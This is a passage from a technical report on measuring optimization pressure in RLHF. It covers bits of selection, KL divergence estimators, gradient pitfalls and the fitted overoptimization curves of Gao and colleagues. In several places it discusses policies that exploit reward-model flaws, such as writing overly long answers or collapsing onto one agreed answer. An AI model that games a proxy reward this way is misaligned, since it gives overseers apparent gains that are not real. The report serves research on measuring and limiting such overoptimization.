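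The baseline is more contentious. Altair imagines space probes landing on a planet under thick cloud and rolling to the bottom of a crater. This result is surprising and scores many bits relative to a smooth planet, where a probe should stay roughly where it lands, but it scores almost none relative to what one would expect after seeing the crater. Altair accepts this and treats the baseline as part of the question, so the user has to choose the expectation against which the score measures surprise.

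Some commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* find that unsatisfactory. If the baseline represents someone's beliefs, learning more about an agent makes its results less surprising, so the agent seems to become less of an optimizer even though it hasn't changed. Another complaint is that getting a taco should count for more in a desert than in Berkeley, but a baseline that reflects this must already include how hard the task is, which is what the measure is meant to determine.

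The standard reply is that the baseline describes a world without the optimizer, and knowing the optimizer better doesn't change that world. If a robot tidies a room that would otherwise be tidy with a probability of 1 in 2,048, the tidy room scores 11 bits, however well one understands the robot. If the owner would have tidied it half the time anyway, it scores 1 bit. One can estimate that probability by observing how often the room ends up tidy without the robot.

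Language models make it easy to see what would happen without the optimizer, because anyone with the model can sample from the reference policy. The baseline is therefore hardly arbitrary within one study, but it can differ between studies, which makes their bit counts hard to compare. If one in a thousand responses from a weak model is at least as good as a given response, that response scores about 10 bits against the weak model. If one in four responses from a stronger model is at least as good, the same response scores 2 bits against the stronger model.

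To estimate the score for a trained policy, experimenters draw M reference responses for each prompt, count the k that have at least as high a proxy reward as the policy's response, and use (k+1)/(M+1) as the share. Adding one to both numbers avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but it also caps the estimate at log₂(M+1). A pool of 1,000 can measure at most 9.97 bits, and measuring 20 bits takes about a million responses per prompt. If many of the policy's responses beat the whole pool, the points on the plot are too far left by an unknown amount. KL divergence doesn't have this ceiling, since experimenters can estimate it from the two models' output probabilities even if the reference model never produces a response as good as the policy's.

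### How much better is better?

A ranking doesn't show how much better one solution is than another. The post *How to measure optimisation power* objects that an AI might find a solution ten thousand bits harder to reach than the human one but only slightly better. Such an AI would have an enormous score but give little reason to worry.

Commenters there replied that this is a fact about the problem. Suppose solutions are worth between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of selection then secures a value of at least 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. No optimizer could gain more than that, so the small gain doesn't show that this optimizer is weak. The reply works well for overoptimization curves because their vertical axis already shows value, so the horizontal axis only has to show how hard the optimizer selected.

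Averaging scores over a policy's outputs makes the objection stronger. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, gives an example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. A policy that always reaches the middle outcome has an expected value of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A policy that reaches the best and the worst outcomes half the time each has an expected value of 2 but scores 0.79 bits. The average score can therefore rise while the expected value falls, even though the outcomes are ranked by that same value.

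Several proposals try to account for how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* starts from the intuition that reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. It replaces the share of probability with a share of value, which is the fraction of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Each outcome's utility is measured relative to that of the worst outcome.

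The replacement doesn't deliver what the intuition asks for. The worst outcome contributes nothing to the total, so the second best of three always has a share of 1 and scores zero, however good it is. The post itself points to another flaw, which is that the score depends on the worst outcome on the list even if that outcome can never happen. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 9 and 10, reaching the best scores 0.93 bits. Add an impossible outcome worth −1,000 and the score becomes 1.58 bits. (The post claims that such an addition can push the score as low as one likes. By its own definition, the score approaches Yudkowsky's original measure instead, which here is log₂ 3.)

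The same post examines John Wentworth's idea of turning a utility function into a probability distribution in which each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability. Maximizing expected utility is then exactly equivalent to minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome under that distribution. But because each unit of utility corresponds to one bit, doubling all the utilities doubles the bits, so two reward models with different scales would again give different bit counts for the same behaviour.

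*Optimisation Measures* explains why a fix is hard to find. It lists six reasonable requirements for a measure: it should vary continuously, ignore the scale of the utilities, ignore their zero point, equal zero when expected utility stays the same, rise whenever expected utility rises, and be an average of scores for individual outcomes. The sequel proves that only rescaled versions of expected utility itself satisfy all six, and these add no information to a plot that already shows reward.

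Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that drops the last requirement. It is the smallest KL divergence between the baseline and any distribution over outcomes with an expected utility at least as high as the one achieved. This is the smallest change that could have produced so good a result, so changes that don't help no longer count. In the earlier example, optimization raises the share of response A from 50% to 90%. If A is the better response, Garrabrant's measure gives 0.74 bits instead of 0.53, because he puts the baseline first in the divergence, and it stays at 0.74 if training also changes the model's tone. However, the measure can score only a whole policy, not a single response.

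### Luck

About one draw in a thousand from the reference policy scores 10 bits or more without any optimization. A single score can't distinguish luck from skill, because it depends only on the outcome.

Averaging solves most of the problem. The score of a random draw has a mean and standard deviation of 1.44 bits, so the average over 100 independent draws should nearly always be within about 0.3 bits of 1.44. Chance alone does not explain a policy's average of 3 bits over 100 different prompts.

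A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raises an objection that is also made to p-values in statistics. Bits are computed from the share of outcomes at least as good as the observed one, but evidence for an optimizer depends on how probable the observed outcome itself is with and without one. If every optimizer that might be present would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that none is present, even though chance produces an outcome at least that good only once in 1,024 tries. Bits accurately describe where an outcome ranks, but inferring an optimizer from them requires an assumption about what optimizers usually achieve.

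### Bits of observation and bits of optimization

Bits also measure information, so a natural conjecture is that an agent that observes k more bits about its surroundings can perform at most k more bits of optimization.

To test it, one needs a definition of optimization that covers an agent acting on what it sees. Give the agent a randomly chosen goal, let it act, and ask how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome alone. The largest amount that any strategy can achieve is the agent's capacity in bits. (This is yet another meaning of the word: it counts how many different outcomes the agent can reliably bring about, and it doesn't use a ranking.)

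The conjecture holds in the simplest example. The agent sets one switch, a coin flip sets another, and a lamp lights if the two differ. An agent that can't see the coin has no influence over the lamp, because the lamp lights half the time whatever the agent does. If the agent can see the coin, it can turn the lamp on or off at will, so one bit of observation raises its capacity from zero to one bit.

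A password-protected machine is a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose the machine displays any million-bit message that comes with the correct 50-bit password, and otherwise displays nothing. An agent without the password has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, so its capacity is about a billionth of a bit. An agent that has seen the password can display any message, so its capacity is a million bits. Observing 50 bits has therefore added a million bits of optimization, and a longer message would increase the gain without requiring a longer password.

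A single bit of observation can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent submits a number with 1,000 binary digits, and the machine displays it only if its parity (odd or even) matches a hidden coin flip. An agent that sees the coin can convey 999 bits, since the coin determines only the last digit. An agent that can't see it loses about half its submissions, so its capacity is roughly 500 bits. Seeing the coin therefore adds about 500 bits, and it would add about 5,000 if the numbers had 10,000 digits. The gain has no fixed limit, but it is limited relative to the agent's capacity without the observation, because an agent that can't see the bit can still guess it. If that capacity is C, seeing the bit can raise it to at most 2C + 2.

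Passwords are admittedly a contrived example, since the 50 bits work only because somebody built a machine that responds to them and the agent knows how it works. But many such machines exist, and the number of bits of selection doesn't depend on who built them. An outcome with a probability of one in a million under the baseline scores 19.9 bits whether the agent searched a million possibilities or read the answer off a slip of paper.

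The number of bits also doesn't measure effort. Another commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compares subtracting two numbers with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. If the tasks are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, solving either scores the same number of bits, even though subtraction is easy and no known method solves all such formulas quickly. Exhaustive search also gets the full score if it has time to finish. Defenders reply that an agent with a deadline would fail if it searched exhaustively, so resource limits do affect the score by changing the outcome. That is true for a particular agent on particular hardware, but one still can't infer the computing time from the score.

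For language models, the difference is largely in when the work is done. Yudkowsky remarks that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue only had to build it once, while the program had to work through every game afresh. Best-of-1,000 likewise requires generating a thousand responses to every prompt. A policy trained to the same average score with reinforcement learning requires more work during training, but then needs to generate only one response per prompt.

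## Measuring KL divergence during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no counterpart to the best-of-n formula for KL divergence. How far the policy moves depends on the reward, the learning rate, the length of the run and other factors, so experimenters have to estimate the KL divergence at each checkpoint. They can't compute it exactly because the definition sums over every possible response. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell explain in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) that there are infinitely many responses and little hope of an exact shortcut for neural networks. Experimenters therefore draw responses from the optimized policy, compute the probability of each under both that policy and the initial one, and average the logarithm of the ratio.

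### From tokens to whole responses

A language model writes one token at a time. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

log [π(y) / π₀(y)] = Σ_t log [π(y_t | y_<t) / π₀(y_t | y_<t)]

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. Averaging both sides over responses from the optimized policy shows that the KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of its token-level terms.

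Take a model whose response is either the single token A or the token B followed by C or D. The reference policy makes both choices at even odds. After optimization, the model starts with B 80% of the time and then picks C 90% of the time. Over whole responses, the divergence is

0.2 × ln (0.2 / 0.5) + 0.72 × ln (0.72 / 0.25) + 0.08 × ln (0.08 / 0.25) = 0.487 nats.

Computed token by token, the divergence is 0.193 nats at the first choice and 0.368 nats at the second, which only 80% of responses reach. The sum is 0.193 + 0.8 × 0.368, which is again 0.487 nats.

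Training logs often show an average per token instead. Dividing by the average response length here, 1.8 tokens, gives 0.271 nats per token. Averaging within each response first and then across responses gives 0.152. All three numbers could be labeled "KL", but the last is not a divergence, because it can be negative. Suppose the reference policy gives a one-token answer half the time and a ten-token answer half the time, and training only raises the long answer's probability to 90%. The true divergence is 0.368 nats, but the average of the per-response averages is −0.108.

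The difference between totals and averages matters most when response length changes during training. Gao and colleagues mention optimized policies that wrote very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. If the average response grows from 200 to 600 tokens while per-token KL falls from 0.03 to 0.02 nats, the whole-response KL doubles from 6 to 12 nats, but a plot with per-token KL on its horizontal axis would show the policy moving back towards the reference. Only the whole-response total is in the same unit as the best-of-n formula. A logged per-token average of 0.01 nats puts the policy 10 nats from the reference if responses run to 1,000 tokens.

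### Three estimators

*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), a blog post that most later work on the subject starts from, compares three ways of estimating KL from samples. Here r is π₀(y)/π(y), the reciprocal of the density ratio. Schulman tested the estimators on two pairs of normal distributions with equal variance, one with a true KL of 0.005 nats and the other with 0.5 nats. The table gives each estimator's bias and single-sample standard deviation, both divided by the true KL.

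| Estimator | Formula | Bias at 0.005 | Std. dev. at 0.005 | Bias at 0.5 | Std. dev. at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | ½ (log r)² | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
| k3 | (r − 1) − log r | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

The first estimator, k1, is the log ratio. Its average is correct, but it is negative for any response that has become less likely, and when the two policies are close, positive and negative samples nearly cancel. At a true KL of 0.005, it takes about 40,000 samples with k1 to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true value, and about 200 with k3.

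The k3 estimator adds r − 1 to k1. This term averages zero under the optimized policy, so it does not change the mean. It also tends to be high when k1 is low, which reduces the variance. k3 is never negative. Schulman concluded that k3 seemed strictly better than the other two estimators.

That conclusion does not carry over to large divergences. When the normal example is extended to a true KL of 10 nats, roughly where many overoptimization curves peak, k2 averages 60 nats. The standard deviation of k1 is 4.5 nats, while that of k3 is about 22,000. Nearly every sample has r close to zero, and occasional samples with an enormous r bring the average of r up to 1.

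Amini and colleagues encountered this problem with a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. With one response to each of 512 prompts, k1 averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 applied to whole responses averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Occasional negative reviews caused the problem, because the original model assigned them far higher probability than the fine-tuned one did. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low average to numerical instability. Missing the rarest samples would also lower it.

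Most training code avoids most of this problem by applying k3 to each token and summing the results. The sum is also an unbiased estimate. If the 10 nats were spread evenly over 200 independent tokens, the sum would have a standard deviation of about 1 nat, compared with 4.5 for k1. The advantage shrinks when most of the divergence comes from a few tokens, as can happen when a policy exploits a flaw in the reward.

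Amini and colleagues propose a less noisy estimator. At each position in a sampled response, they compute the exact KL divergence between the two models' distributions over the next token, using the whole vocabulary, and add these up. Statisticians call this kind of averaging over possible next tokens Rao–Blackwellization. The estimator is unbiased, never negative, and never noisier than k1. In the example with tokens A to D, it gives 0.193 for the response A and 0.561 for the other two. Its standard deviation is 0.15 nats, compared with 0.92 for k1. On the film reviews, the standard deviation fell less, from 0.16 to 0.11, but that still halves the number of responses needed for a given precision. However, the code has to keep both models' full next-token distributions instead of one probability per token.

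### The right value with the wrong gradient

Plotting the KL divergence requires only its value, but training with a KL penalty also requires its gradient, which describes how the divergence changes with the policy's weights. An estimator can be right for one and wrong for the other. Changing the weights changes both the log ratio of each response and how often the policy gives that response. Standard software differentiates the estimate on responses it has already sampled, so it accounts for the change in the log ratios but not the change in how often each response is given. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) warns that this procedure does not usually produce the gradient of the KL divergence.

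The two-response example from the start of the report shows how large the error can be. The reference policy assigns A and B equal probability, and the optimized policy assigns A a probability of 0.9. The last column shows how fast the KL appears to rise as the probability of A increases.

| | Average value | Std. dev. of one sample | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| True KL | 0.368 | | 2.20 |
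| k1 | 0.368 | 0.66 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.285 | 0.34 | 2.20 |
| k3 | 0.368 | 0.67 | 4.44 |

The gradient of k1 is zero on average because making A more likely makes B less likely, and the two effects on the log ratio cancel. A penalty that uses this gradient adds noise to training without restraining the policy. The gradient of k3 is that of the divergence in the other direction, KL(reference‖policy). Only k2 has the right gradient, although its value is wrong. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derive the same pattern for language models in general, and the latter proposes an estimator that combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2.

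Alternatively, the code can subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number and let the reinforcement learning algorithm make high-KL responses less likely. This includes only the second effect. The first effect averages zero for k1, so using k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, but using k3 does not.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested these combinations by training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Putting k1 in the loss, the quantity the software differentiates, made several runs unstable. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every penalty strength they tried. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, which is the usual choice in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores several responses to the same prompt against their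 average. At a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model did better with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside its training domain.

These comparisons hold the coefficient fixed, but the strength of the penalty still varies between estimators. In the table above, k3 gives a gradient twice as large as the true one. Shah and colleagues also found that smaller coefficients gave better results with both stable methods, so part of k1's advantage could come from a weaker effective penalty.

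The KL estimator used for the penalty in training and the one used to plot the horizontal axis of an overoptimization curve are separate choices. The logged KL can be accurate even when the penalty does nothing to limit it.

### Reference, prompts, temperature and direction

A KL value also depends on the reference policy. A model that goes through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning has at least two possible references, the base model and the fine-tuned model. Gao and colleagues measured KL from the fine-tuned model, while Shah and colleagues measured it from the model they started with in each run.

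Some methods change the reference during training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) study reference resets in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. These resets periodically replace the reference in the penalty with the current policy, so the logged KL drops to zero at each reset even though the policy is as far from its starting point as before. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a reference that continuously follows an average of recent policies, so the KL from it mostly reflects recent changes to the policy.

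The KL values logged before each reset can't be added up to get the divergence from the original model. In Schulman's normal example, moving the mean by one standard deviation gives 0.5 nats. If a second stage moves it by another standard deviation in the same direction, the divergence from the original model is 2 nats, not 1. It is 1 nat if the second stage moves in an unrelated direction, and zero if the second stage undoes the first. Gao and colleagues assumed the first case when they analysed repeated rounds of RLHF, and left testing that assumption to later work. The safe course is to keep the original model and measure every checkpoint against it.

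PPO's objective implicitly penalizes the divergence between the policy just before an update and the policy after it, which limits how fast the policy changes. This divergence is easy to confuse with the policy's distance from the start of the run, but it is a poor measure of that distance.

The KL divergence is also an average over prompts, and a policy can move a long way on some prompts and hardly at all on others. The KL and gold reward plotted at each point should therefore be measured on the same prompts. If the KL comes from training batches and the gold reward from held-out questions, the plot compares how far the policy moved on one set of prompts with how well it performed on another.

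Changing the sampling temperature changes the policy. Suppose a model has two options for a token, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Halving the temperature changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, a divergence of 0.08 nats. Over 200 such tokens, an untrained model sampled at half temperature diverges by 16 nats from the same model at normal temperature. Whether to count this divergence depends on the purpose of the plot, but the samples and the probabilities must use the same temperature. If the two-response policy above generates at half temperature and the code computes its probabilities at normal temperature, k1 averages 0.561 nats. The true divergence is 0.368 nats at normal temperature and 0.627 at half temperature.

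Responses from an earlier version of the policy cause the same kind of error. Large training runs often use slightly outdated responses because generation and weight updates happen in parallel. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that the k3 estimate is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy being measured. On other tokens it stays nonnegative but no longer estimates the KL in either direction, so the error isn't visible in the log. Amini and colleagues correct for this by weighting each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older policy that generated it. Shah and colleagues note that these weights vary wildly for long responses. Measuring a saved checkpoint's KL on new responses sampled from that checkpoint avoids the problem.

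Papers name the two directions of the KL divergence inconsistently, so writing out the formula avoids ambiguity. Shah and colleagues call D(π ‖ π₀), with the optimized policy first, the reverse KL, while *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses "reverse" for D(π₀ ‖ π).

### The penalty coefficient and the KL reached

Training with a KL penalty maximizes

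average reward − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

where β is the penalty coefficient. Developers choose β before the run, whereas the KL divergence is a result that they measure afterwards. The same β can lead to very different divergences. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so coefficients from studies with different reward models are not comparable.

The same β can affect prompts differently, even within one run. The exact optimum of this objective is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled (exponential tilting). With a pass/fail reward and β = 0.2, the odds of passing grow by a factor of e⁵, about 148. A prompt that starts with a 50% pass rate ends at 99%, with a divergence of 0.65 nats, while one that starts at 1% ends at 60%, with a divergence of 2.1 nats. Dymetman considers β opaque for this reason and suggests choosing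 a target pass rate and calculating β from it. Actual runs also stop short of the optimum or converge on something else, so the divergence still has to be measured, not just calculated from β and the formula.

Gao and colleagues reported in 2022 that, without a penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so twice the steps meant about four times the KL. With stronger penalties, the divergence levelled off. The normal example suggests a reason for the quadratic growth. If every step moves the policy by the same amount in the same direction, the total shift is proportional to the number of steps, and the KL is proportional to the square of that shift. If the steps were in unrelated directions, the KL would grow only in proportion to their number.

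The researchers also found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. Runs with different penalty coefficients followed the same curve of gold reward against KL, and a larger coefficient only made a run settle at an earlier point on it. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold, so they left it out of their other experiments. They warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and they could not explain why PPO's implicit limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

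Later experiments are relevant to the early-stopping result but don't settle it. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with k1 and 18 with their own estimator, over a range of coefficients, and plotted reward against KL. They then identified the models that no other model beat on both measures. Their estimator produced 76% of these models, and 95% of the ones with a KL below 5 nats. The way a penalty is implemented can therefore change how much reward a policy gets at a given KL. But the reward on this plot was the sentiment score that training optimized, so it corresponds to the proxy reward in Gao and colleagues' work. Gao and colleagues had also seen the penalty shift the proxy curve, and their early-stopping claim was about the gold curve.

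Reference resets provide more relevant evidence. If every stage reached its exact optimum, k stages with coefficient β would end at the same policy as a single run with coefficient β/k, because each stage multiplies the probabilities by the same exponential. Resets would then achieve nothing that a smaller coefficient could not. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets led to policies on which the reward model was more accurate, and to better results on a summarization task. This suggests that the path of optimization matters as well as the penalty. However, better results alone could also come from stopping at a better point on the same curve of gold reward against KL. A clear counterexample would need higher gold reward at equal KL.

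### Training without a KL penalty

Some recent reasoning models are trained without a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues give two examples from 2025, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo, whose developers dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. Dymetman cites two other groups from that year who advocate dropping it because they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. The argument is plausible when a program checks responses against a known answer, because the check's reliability changes little as the policy moves away from its starting point. A reward model learns from the initial policy's responses and may become inaccurate as the policy moves away from them. Ackermann and colleagues caution that dropping the penalty invites reward hacking when the reward comes from a trained model or from a language model acting as a judge.

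The practice is far from universal. GRPO originally included the penalty, and Shah and colleagues still described KL regularization as ubiquitous in December 2025. They found that a small penalty kept training from breaking down in runs that used outdated responses. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a KL term in its objective for training on mathematics problems without known answers.

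Researchers can still measure KL when they train without the penalty, using the original model, a saved checkpoint and fresh responses. At 10 nats in the normal example, 400 responses bring the standard error of k1 down to about 0.2 nats. Many studies of reasoning models nevertheless plot performance against training steps. Ye and colleagues do so for several methods that reward a model for giving the same final answer as most of its other attempts. Accuracy on held-out problems rose early and then fell sharply, while the number of different final answers shrank until the model gave the same one across whole batches. This is an overoptimization curve with training steps in place of KL on the horizontal axis, agreement as the proxy reward and correctness as the gold reward.

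A training step is one update of the weights, and its effect on the policy depends on the learning rate, the KL penalty, the batch size and the model. Gao and colleagues found that their 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL than their 1.2-billion-parameter policy after the same number of steps. Since gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, the larger policy must have peaked at a later step. Plotting gold reward against steps instead of KL would therefore make the larger policy look more resistant to overoptimization.

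Counting episodes, the responses that the policy has generated and received a reward for, removes one of these dependencies. A step with 64 prompts and 8 responses to each uses 512 episodes, while a step with 256 prompts and 16 responses to each uses 4,096. But an episode may exert no optimization pressure. In GRPO, if all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, each reward equals the average and contributes nothing to the update. A run can therefore use thousands of episodes on problems that the model always solves or never solves without their rewards changing the policy.

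Compute, measured in arithmetic operations or processor hours, instead shows the resources used to obtain a result. Of the three axes, only compute can include best-of-n, provided that the plot counts the compute used to generate n responses each time somebody uses the system. Compute also rises with model size and response length. If a policy learns to write answers three times as long, each further training step uses much more compute, even if the weights change no more than before.

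## Why curves are drawn against the square root of KL

On the square-root scale that Gao and colleagues used for KL divergence, the stretch from 0 to 1 nat is as wide as the stretch from 1 to 4 or from 4 to 9. They wrote their formulas in terms of

d = √KL

When plotted against the square root of KL, the proxy reward rises almost linearly, which makes it easy to see where the gold reward diverges from it. This near-linearity has a mathematical explanation that depends on how the rewards of reference responses are distributed.

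### How much reward a nat can buy

Suppose the rewards of reference responses to a prompt follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and optimization moves the whole distribution up by s standard deviations without changing its shape. Let x be a response's reward, in standard deviations above the old mean. Its density ratio is

exp[−(x−s)²/2] / exp[−x²/2] = exp(s·x − s²/2)

The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm, s·x − s²/2, over the optimized policy. Under that policy x averages s, so the divergence is s² − s²/2, or

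KL = s²/2 nats

Raising reward by one standard deviation therefore requires a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, raising it by two requires 2 nats, and raising it by three requires 4.5 nats. A divergence of K nats gives a gain of √(2K) standard deviations, so doubling the gain requires four times the divergence.

No other policy can gain more on the same budget. The proof uses a standard inequality: for any function f of the response, the average of f under the optimized policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the reference policy. Let f be t times the reward's excess over its reference mean, where t is any positive number. If the rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, the logarithm equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

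gain ≤ K/t + t·σ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The proof still works if the logarithm is smaller than t²σ²/2. Rewards that meet this condition for every t are sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution. Mroueh proves the bound for all sub-Gaussian rewards and notes that a better algorithm can't exceed it. The bound fails for heavy-tailed rewards.

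All bounded rewards are sub-Gaussian, with σ at most half the width of their range. For a pass/fail reward, σ is at most 0.5 and the bound becomes √(K/2). If half of the reference responses pass, a policy that always passes has a KL divergence of at least 0.69 nats from the reference. The bound on the gain at 0.69 nats is 0.59, and the actual gain is 0.5. If only 1% of reference responses pass, a policy that always passes needs at least 4.61 nats. The bound is then 1.52, which is useless because the reward can't rise by more than 1.

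Best-of-n sampling comes close to the bound when rewards are normal. The table gives both the bound and the expected maximum of n draws, in standard deviations.

| n | KL, in nats | Bound, √(2K) | Expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.47 | 4.27 |

Best-of-n achieves 91% of the gain possible at the same KL when n = 4, and just over 95% when n = 60,000. It falls short because it narrows the distribution of rewards as well as shifting it upward, and the narrowing adds to the KL without raising the average. At n = 1,000, the distribution is about a third of its original width.

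The KL on a plot is an average over prompts, and for a given average, the maximum possible gain is lower when KL is uneven across prompts. Suppose σ is the same for every prompt. With 10 nats on each prompt, the average gain can reach 4.47 standard deviations. With 20 nats on half the prompts and none on the rest, the average KL is still 10 nats, but the average gain can reach only 3.16 standard deviations.

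### An earlier argument from small changes

The pattern was known before Gao and colleagues named d. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) saw reward rise roughly in proportion to √KL while training assistants at Anthropic. The curves for different policies were roughly parallel when they used the same reward models throughout.

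They explained this by assuming that the policy changes only a little. KL divergence has its minimum of zero at the reference policy, so for small changes it grows with the square of the change, while the average reward grows in direct proportion to the change. In the two-response example, raising the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.55 gives a KL divergence of 0.005 nats. Raising it to 0.60 doubles the gain in average reward but quadruples the KL divergence, to 0.020 nats.

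Bai and colleagues inferred from the straight line that most of RLHF training stays within this range of small changes. That doesn't follow, because normally distributed rewards give the same line at any distance. At 10 nats, the logarithm of the density ratio averages 10, so a typical response has become about 22,000 times as likely, which is not a small change.

Their bolder guess, that the linear relation might be an upper limit on reward, has held up better, since Mroueh proved such a limit for sub-Gaussian rewards. They also suggested replacing √KL with a length from Fisher geometry, which is the length of the shortest path between two policies if each tiny step counts as √(2·KL). This length is the same in both directions. When the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.9, it is 0.93, while √(2·KL) is 0.86 in one direction and 1.01 in the other.

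### The fitted curves and their peaks

For the gold reward R, measured from the reference policy's average, Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to best-of-n and another to reinforcement learning:

R = d(α − β·d) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, α sets how steeply the curve climbs at first, and β sets how strongly it bends.

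A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning it is α − β − β·log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values of d into the formulas gives the heights of the peaks.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at the peak | α²/(4β²) | e^(2α/β − 2) |
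| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL where the gain is back to zero | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum best-of-n score, but according to the formula it is the position of the peak.) The reinforcement learning curve declines more gently. At four times the KL at which each curve peaks, best-of-n has lost its entire gain, while reinforcement learning retains 61% of its peak gain.

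The peak is much harder to locate for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n, because its position depends exponentially on α/β. An estimated α/β of 3 puts the peak at about 55 nats, but if the true β is 10% lower, the peak is at 106 nats. The same error moves the best-of-n peak by only 23%. The coefficients also depend on the unit, so anyone who measures KL in bits has to refit or convert them.

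Larger proxies gave smoothly changing coefficients, with an approximately logarithmic trend in the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could even use one α for all proxy sizes and let only β vary. They offer an interpretation of the two coefficients. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent normal noise. Part of the selection then goes to lucky noise, and the expected gain in gold reward is the gain in proxy reward multiplied by

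Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The real gain still follows a straight line, so noise of this kind lowers α but can't produce a peak. Gao and colleagues expect the bend to come mainly from responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

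Mroueh derives an upper bound on gold reward with a similar shape, σ√(2·KL) minus a multiple of a KL divergence. However, he gets the subtracted term by assuming that the proxy's overestimate grows at least in proportion to KL, and the KL in that term is for a different policy, the one that would optimize the gold reward. The bend in the fitted curves therefore remains an empirical finding.

### Where the formulas hold and where they break

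The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that Gao and colleagues used data up to n = 1,000 to successfully predict the results at n = 60,000. This is a real test, but the extrapolation is shorter than the 60-fold increase in n makes it look, because the square root of KL rises by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. They also fitted the reinforcement learning formula to low KL values and extrapolated it to higher ones, but they had chosen that formula after seeing the full curves.

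Near the starting point the reinforcement learning formula is certainly wrong. As d approaches zero, −log d grows without limit and so does the slope, which would make the first tiny step infinitely efficient. If the gold reward is sub-Gaussian, the gain can't exceed √2·σ·d, yet the formula exceeds this at every distance below

d = exp[(α − √2·σ)/β]

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the logarithmic form probably doesn't hold near d = 0. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the initial slope finite, but the extrapolations became substantially worse. They also tried d(α − β·d^γ), which needs a third coefficient, γ, and equals the best-of-n formula when γ = 1. The best fits had a small γ, which makes this form closely resemble the logarithmic one.

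Proxy rewards were harder to fit than gold rewards, although theory would suggest the opposite. For best-of-n, a straight line in d looks right but fits badly, because the measured scores curve slightly downwards. The formulas used for gold reward gave a much lower fitted β, and their extrapolations were too low at high KL for both methods. The proxy scores probably have a thinner upper tail than a normal distribution, because with normal rewards the expected maximum would curve very slightly upwards against d, as the rising percentages for best-of-n show.

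### Do distances add up over rounds of training?

Developers often repeat RLHF. They collect new preferences on the current policy's responses, train a new reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the result of k rounds, assuming that α and β stay constant and that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k take the policy a distance d from its starting point. Each round then contributes (d/k)·[α − β·log(d/k)], and together they give

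R = d(α − β·log d + β·log k)

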